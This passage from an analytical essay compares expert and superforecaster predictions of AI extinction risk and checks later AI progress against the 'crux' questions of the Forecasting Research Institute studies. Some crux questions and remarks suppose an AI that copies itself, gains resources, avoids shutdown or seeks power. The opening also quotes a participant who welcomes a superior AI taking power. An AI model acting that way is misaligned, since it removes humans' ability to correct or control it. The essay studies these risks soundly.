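Some participants did not think it would be bad for AI to displace humans. One skeptic, who expected AI to absorb human values, said that in most situations they would be upset if a vastly superior AI did not take power. We therefore cannot tell how worried someone is from the date at which they expect AI to become dominant, although an early date leaves less time to make AI safe.

### Most of humanity or everyone

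The two groups' median forecasts for the death of more than 60% of humanity are 1% and 32%. This is a 32-fold gap, compared with 250-fold for their initial forecasts of existential catastrophe. Because the gap is still large, the disagreement is not mainly about whether a few people would survive an AI disaster.

Dividing each group's initial median for existential catastrophe by its initial median for mass death gives a rough estimate of the share of such disasters that the group expected to become existential catastrophes. The result is about 78% for the concerned group (25% / 32%) and about 10% for the skeptics (0.1% / 1%). This difference accounts for a factor of about eight in the original disagreement. The remaining factor of 32 comes from how likely each group thought AI was to kill most people.

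The participants had argued at length about the smaller factor. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea, and doubted that a disaster elsewhere would destroy it. Ike noted that more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming, and asked why an AI powerful enough to kill 60% of humanity would regard the other 40% as a threat. Pascal thought such an AI would be clever enough to wait until it could be certain of killing everyone.

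The skeptics differed on how much more likely the death of 60% of humanity was than extinction. Hank thought it was four or five times as likely, because AI could unintentionally cause famine by damaging a major crop, while killing everyone would take weapons that did not yet exist. Dean gave the two almost the same probability, 2.1% and 1.5%. When Blake put the chance of 60% dying at 1.5%, Wesley concluded that most of their disagreement was not about how hard humans are to kill. The medians support Wesley's conclusion, though Blake called the disagreement "a mix".

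### Expecting the best as well as the worst

The survey's most important result for the worst-case explanation is that the concerned group was also more hopeful than the skeptics about what AI could do for humanity. The concerned group gave a 38% chance that people would develop and use powerful AI by 2100 and that median well-being would rise above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave 13.5%. The concerned group thought this outcome was more than twice as likely as extinction.

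These figures suggest that the concerned group could imagine benign futures, although Blake had complained that they found it much easier to imagine disaster than "far more benign scenarios". Among futures in which people use powerful AI and avoid both extinction and the loss of half the population, the concerned group's medians imply a probability of about three-quarters for very high well-being, compared with about 30% for the skeptics. General pessimism or an anxious temperament should have lowered the concerned group's forecasts of good outcomes as well as raising their forecasts of bad ones.

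The groups seem to have disagreed about how much AI would change the world, for better or worse. The concerned group gave extinction and very high well-being a combined probability of about 54%, while the skeptics gave them less than 14%. The skeptics put more weight on a world with ordinary levels of well-being (25.5%, against 10% for the concerned group) or one in which people had not widely adopted powerful AI. We would expect this if the skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and the concerned group thought AI would break that pattern.

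The difference in hope is less clear than it looks from the medians. The concerned group's 38% fell within the middle half of the skeptics' forecasts, so a substantial minority of skeptics were at least as optimistic. FRI also discarded one skeptic's answers to the well-being questions because of a wording error.

The concerned group's optimism also doesn't show that its extinction forecasts are accurate. Vivid scenarios can be utopian as well as disastrous, and someone who spends years thinking about transformed futures may overestimate the probability of both. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, they would then give too little to the undramatic futures in between, which is where the concerned group's forecasts were lower. The survey is therefore good evidence against a bias towards bad news, but much weaker evidence against a bias towards dramatic stories.

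A forecaster could also overestimate the chance of extinction without misjudging the chance of the best outcome. If the true chance of extinction is 1%, for example, a forecaster could say 15% by taking 14 points from the less dramatic futures, and still correctly give the best outcome 38%. Only evidence about extinction, or about the steps leading to it, could reveal the error.

### Acting on a 1% risk

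Many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts alarming. Blake described a 1.5% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as "low but still exceptionally worrisome", and objected to the group's label, saying that skeptics were concerned about risk too. Another skeptic called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes".

Blake also saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of such a disaster. Blake wanted governments and academics to imagine worst-case scenarios and take precautions against them, but accused the concerned group of letting such scenarios distort their forecasts. These views are consistent because Blake accepted something close to possibilism in the decision sense and rejected it in the belief sense.

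Blake's view of policy works for precautions that do little harm, but not for all of them. Killing 60% of today's population would mean about 4.8 billion deaths. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the measure saves 4.8 million lives on average, and if it is 25%, it saves 120 million. Safety tests that caused 100,000 deaths by slightly delaying new medicines would be worthwhile in both cases. A ten-year halt that removed the same share of the risk but caused 20 million deaths by delaying medical progress would be worthwhile only at 25%. People who agree that a 1% risk is too high can therefore still disagree about measures that would do a lot of harm.

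The groups' other forecasts affect this calculation too. The concerned group expected more harm from AI but also more benefit, so they would expect to lose more than the skeptics would if its development stopped permanently. A temporary delay to make AI safe would mostly postpone the benefits. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 may prefer to wait until people know more about how AI behaves before taking drastic measures. But if AI is likely to become dominant by 2045, waiting could leave no time to act.

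The two sides also disagreed about how much protection society would provide without further effort. James compared human responses to an immune system because early harm from AI would provoke stronger defences. Riley thought regulation usually came years after the first problems. Riley also feared that each company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of becoming rich, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk.

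James saw a difficulty in his own position, which he called a "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high and he expected their worry to lead to better safeguards. But he thought it was perhaps unwise to be more confident than the researchers themselves that they would succeed. A low forecast of this kind depends on people taking the danger seriously, so it doesn't justify relaxing. A skeptic's 1% estimate, for example, would no longer apply if governments cut back on safety because of it.

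For decisions that depend on the size of the risk, Karger recommended trying both groups' figures. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.3% and 3%, there is no need to decide which group to trust. If the answer changes, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, people should be less sure of it. Rodriguez cited the economist Matt Clancy's work on whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, in which using the experts' estimates gave very different results from using the superforecasters'. Karger thought people who disagreed about the risk might still agree on which policies to adopt and what research to fund, but the follow-up study did not ask its participants to choose between policies with stated costs.

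## What the resolved questions show

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but many of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Those answers test one version of the missing-information explanation, that superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they did not realise how fast AI was advancing.

### AI progress surprised both groups

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of the year. The questions covered AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what later happened.

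| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
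| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now trust the experts more about AI progress. If the four results were independent, multiplying the four ratios, as Bayes' rule requires, would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same improvement in language models probably caused all four. If they amount to one result, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

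Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on MATH and other tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the superforecasters were furthest off. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. The first year's results were available by then, so the superforecasters' second error is hard to explain by missing information alone. They may have seen the rapid progress and expected it to slow down.

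### Why the groups were equally accurate overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. FRI compared scores in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other.

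Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to change score well on such questions, whether or not they would recognise an exception.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, because they did worse on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

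Experts thus expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in two unrelated fields, and they were closer to the truth in only one of them. That fits the explanation based on different starting assumptions. If superforecasters had simply known less about each subject, they should have done worse on hydrogen too. The climate errors also fit poorly with worst-case reasoning, because the experts were too hopeful about technologies meant to prevent harm. (The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, however, and two climate results are not many.)

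The questions about unlikely events are another weak test of worst-case reasoning. If experts had greatly exaggerated these dangers, they should have lost accuracy when the dangers did not happen, but they scored about as well as superforecasters. Smaller exaggerations could easily have gone unnoticed, because someone who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01% loses almost no accuracy on a single question.

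FRI also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run forecasting skill may be unrelated to views on extinction, or 38 questions may measure skill too roughly to show a relationship, since luck in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. Most of the questions were also not about AI, so someone could understand AI well and still get an average score.

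### Superforecasters' timelines have caught up

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the first rounds, experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In the April and May 2026 round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this was no longer true of the main questions about timing.

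In that round, FRI asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happened, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

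The superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (80% × 50%). *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because the older definition required AI to replace human labour fully or transform the world as much as if it had.

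Another question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that superforecasters expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half. These figures cover only people who answered both times, so dropout did not cause the change.

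Superforecasters also expected faster progress in software than experts did. They thought that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

Both groups may still be too cautious. Both groups' median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already manage just over three hours. In 2026, AI also substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems. In 2025, the panel's median expert had given a 60% chance of this happening by 2040.

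In 2022, superforecasters lacked information about the pace of AI progress, though much of it did not exist yet. They changed their timelines as it appeared. If missing information was the main reason for their low estimates of extinction risk, those estimates should also have risen towards the experts'.

### Newer estimates of catastrophe

In its next round, in May and June 2026, the panel made forecasts about a catastrophe that AI causes directly, defined much as in the tournament (more than 10% of humanity killed within five years). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

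| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming either scenario.

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for 2100, so the new experts are less worried even when they assume rapid progress. When they assume slow progress, their figure is close to the 2.13% superforecasters gave in 2022. The new panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, while FRI recruited the tournament's experts partly through the effective altruism community. Some of the original gap between experts and superforecasters may therefore have come from which experts took part. But experts in general may also have become less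 worried since 2022, and comparing two different samples cannot rule that out.

FRI's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it does not show whether superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe have risen with their expectations of progress. It does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%, so superforecasters are willing to predict serious harm from AI. However, a catastrophe under the larger definition would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50 deaths that would be enough here, so these answers reveal little about extinction.

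In the earlier round, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Earlier timelines have therefore not made superforecasters more pessimistic than experts.

The surveys after the tournament give a rough idea of how much faster timelines alone should change superforecasters' estimates. At that time, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and, if it arrived, extinction by 2100 a 1% chance. Multiplying these gives 0.13%. Suppose they now put AGI by 2070 at 60% and still think extinction has a 1% chance if it arrives. The result rises to 0.6%. Experts who agreed on the 60%, but kept their own figure of 6% for extinction, would get 3.6%. The superforecasters' estimate would rise almost fivefold and still be only a sixth of the experts'. (This leaves out AGI that arrives after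 2070.)

That calculation assumes that the speed of AI progress does not affect how dangerous AGI is once it arrives. Forecasters on the panel thought it did, because rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In the tournament, the AI experts' forecast of catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. If, in 2022, superforecasters had been certain of slow progress and experts certain of rapid progress, that difference alone could have produced almost the whole gap.

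The follow-up study suggests that it did not. Its skeptics, mostly superforecasters, already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, yet put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. They would have raised that risk fivefold, to 0.5%, if economic growth exceeded 15% in a year by 2070. That increase is proportionally as large as the panel experts' response to rapid progress. But the concerned group's median under the same condition would be 26%, about 50 times as high.

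### The cruxes in December 2026

The follow-up study's 37 questions offer a further check. Seven cannot resolve until about 2030, because they depend on a poll, survey or measurement taken then, and one runs until 2070. Events have already affected several of the others. The table compares the two groups' 2023 forecasts with the situation in early December 2026.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance | Concerned group's chance | Position in December 2026 |
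|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | Happened |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 65% | Depends on "reliably" |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | Very close |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 10% | 25% | Behind the required pace |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | No known finding of all three |
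| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | One has voiced greater alarm |
| One of the top four AI laboratories is in a non-democracy | 20% | 10% | Arguable |

**Mathematics.** The question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is on both lists. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the work at first, but the question allows this as long as key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI. Formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that this condition was met.

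The skeptics had given this a higher probability than the concerned group had, so they were not behind in anticipating this part of AI progress. After such a solution, the median skeptic would not change their forecast of catastrophe, while the concerned group's median would be 20%, compared with about 24% without one.

**Code.** METR's May 2026 result was for tasks on which AI succeeded 80% of the time. Models have improved since, but a system that can finish most long tasks may still be unable to reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Both groups thought AI would probably reach this standard. Reaching it would leave the skeptics' median at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 25%, so it would not bring the groups closer.

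*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, FRI's own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

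The crux would compare a single AI system with the median of ten superforecasters, which is a harder test for AI than Wilson's team contest. Four of the professionals in Wilson's contest still beat every individual AI. But half of the crux's 100 questions would come with long records of past data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that AI's advantage on data-rich questions comes from its access to data, not better judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Some superforecasters on FRI's panel raised it too, although their median forecast was that AI would pass the benchmark by 2028.

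The US economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios, but the growth question asks about the average over seven years. If growth averaged 2.5% from 2024 to 2026, for example, it would need to average about 5.1% over the next four years to reach the threshold. This was one of the six questions whose answers would not change either group's median forecast, so an AI boom that reached the threshold would not settle the dispute.

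The question most likely to narrow the gap between the groups was whether evaluators would find that a leading model had all three dangerous abilities in realistic conditions. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That judgment is hard to reconcile with such a finding, though other evaluators could also resolve the question.

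This question will stay open until there is a positive finding or 2030 ends. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of a positive finding over about seven and a half years, and nearly half of that time has passed without one. If the finding had been equally likely at any time in that period, the chance of one in the remaining years would now be about 14%. But AI is becoming more capable, so most of the original 25% probably applied to the later years, and the lack of a finding so far should lower the group's estimate by less than this calculation suggests.

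Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), so his estimate is unlikely to have halved. Three of the other four could still halve theirs by 2030, but if they do not, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32%.

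In October 2026, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came second on an index of AI ability, behind only an Anthropic model, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). However, the question is about how a panel of experts ranks laboratories, and a laboratory's rivals may have unreleased models that are much better than its best published one. The skeptics had again given the higher probability.

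Other events have come close to meeting the wording of a crux but have not met it. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this was an export control, not a requirement that developers test AI before release. Even a testing requirement would not have moved either group's median. In October, OpenAI stopped training its leading models on the live internet, citing "significant risks". One crux is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power, and restricting a model's training does not count as either.

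The most alarming and the most reassuring events have not happened. No two of the United States, China, Russia and the European Union are officially at war, and AI has not killed 10,000 people in a single disaster, which was the first step in the question about escalating disasters. There has been no enforced international pause in AI development, experts have not agreed on a solution to alignment, and corporate investment in AI has grown instead of collapsing.

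So far, the clearest result is on a question that would hardly affect either group's forecast. Neither group has yet faced a result that it said would change its forecast substantially.

### From short-run accuracy to 2100

People who favour the higher estimates can argue that superforecasters were wrong on the questions that mattered most. The superforecasters' long-run forecasts relied on the world usually changing slowly, and AI broke that pattern within three years. If they underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics, they may also underestimate how quickly it could become too powerful to control.

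Skeptics can reply that their low forecasts depended more on people noticing early harm and keeping control, and that an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show whether people will do either. They can add that the two groups were equally accurate overall, and that AI has become much more capable since 2022 without causing a disaster large enough to have alarmed them. This last point is weak evidence, because the experts put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%, so a few years without such a disaster are almost equally likely on either view.

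Even a reader who fully accepts the first argument need not change their own estimate much. Suppose they gave each group equal weight in 2022 and averaged the two forecasts of extinction, 3% and 0.38%. Their estimate would be about 1.7%. If the AI results made the experts' view three times as credible, it would rise to 2.3%, and at 65 times as credible, it would still be just under 3%. An equally strong result against the experts would have cut it to about 0.4%. The experts' forecast already dominates a simple average, so evidence in their favour has less room to change it. (All of this assumes that skill at predicting test scores carries over fully to predicting extinction, which is the point in dispute.)

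Rosenberg and colleagues do not settle how much to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves that year. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction. That would be a better test than the one in 2025, but five to eight years is still short compared with the 78 years that the forecasts for 2100 cover.

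Researchers face the same problem with AI forecasters. FRI has launched a dashboard where several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how that success "decays" on other kinds, including questions about what would follow if some event occurred. Unlike superforecasters, AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers could measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions become longer-range or more unusual. They could not measure accuracy on extinction itself, because there will never be a set of resolved questions about it.
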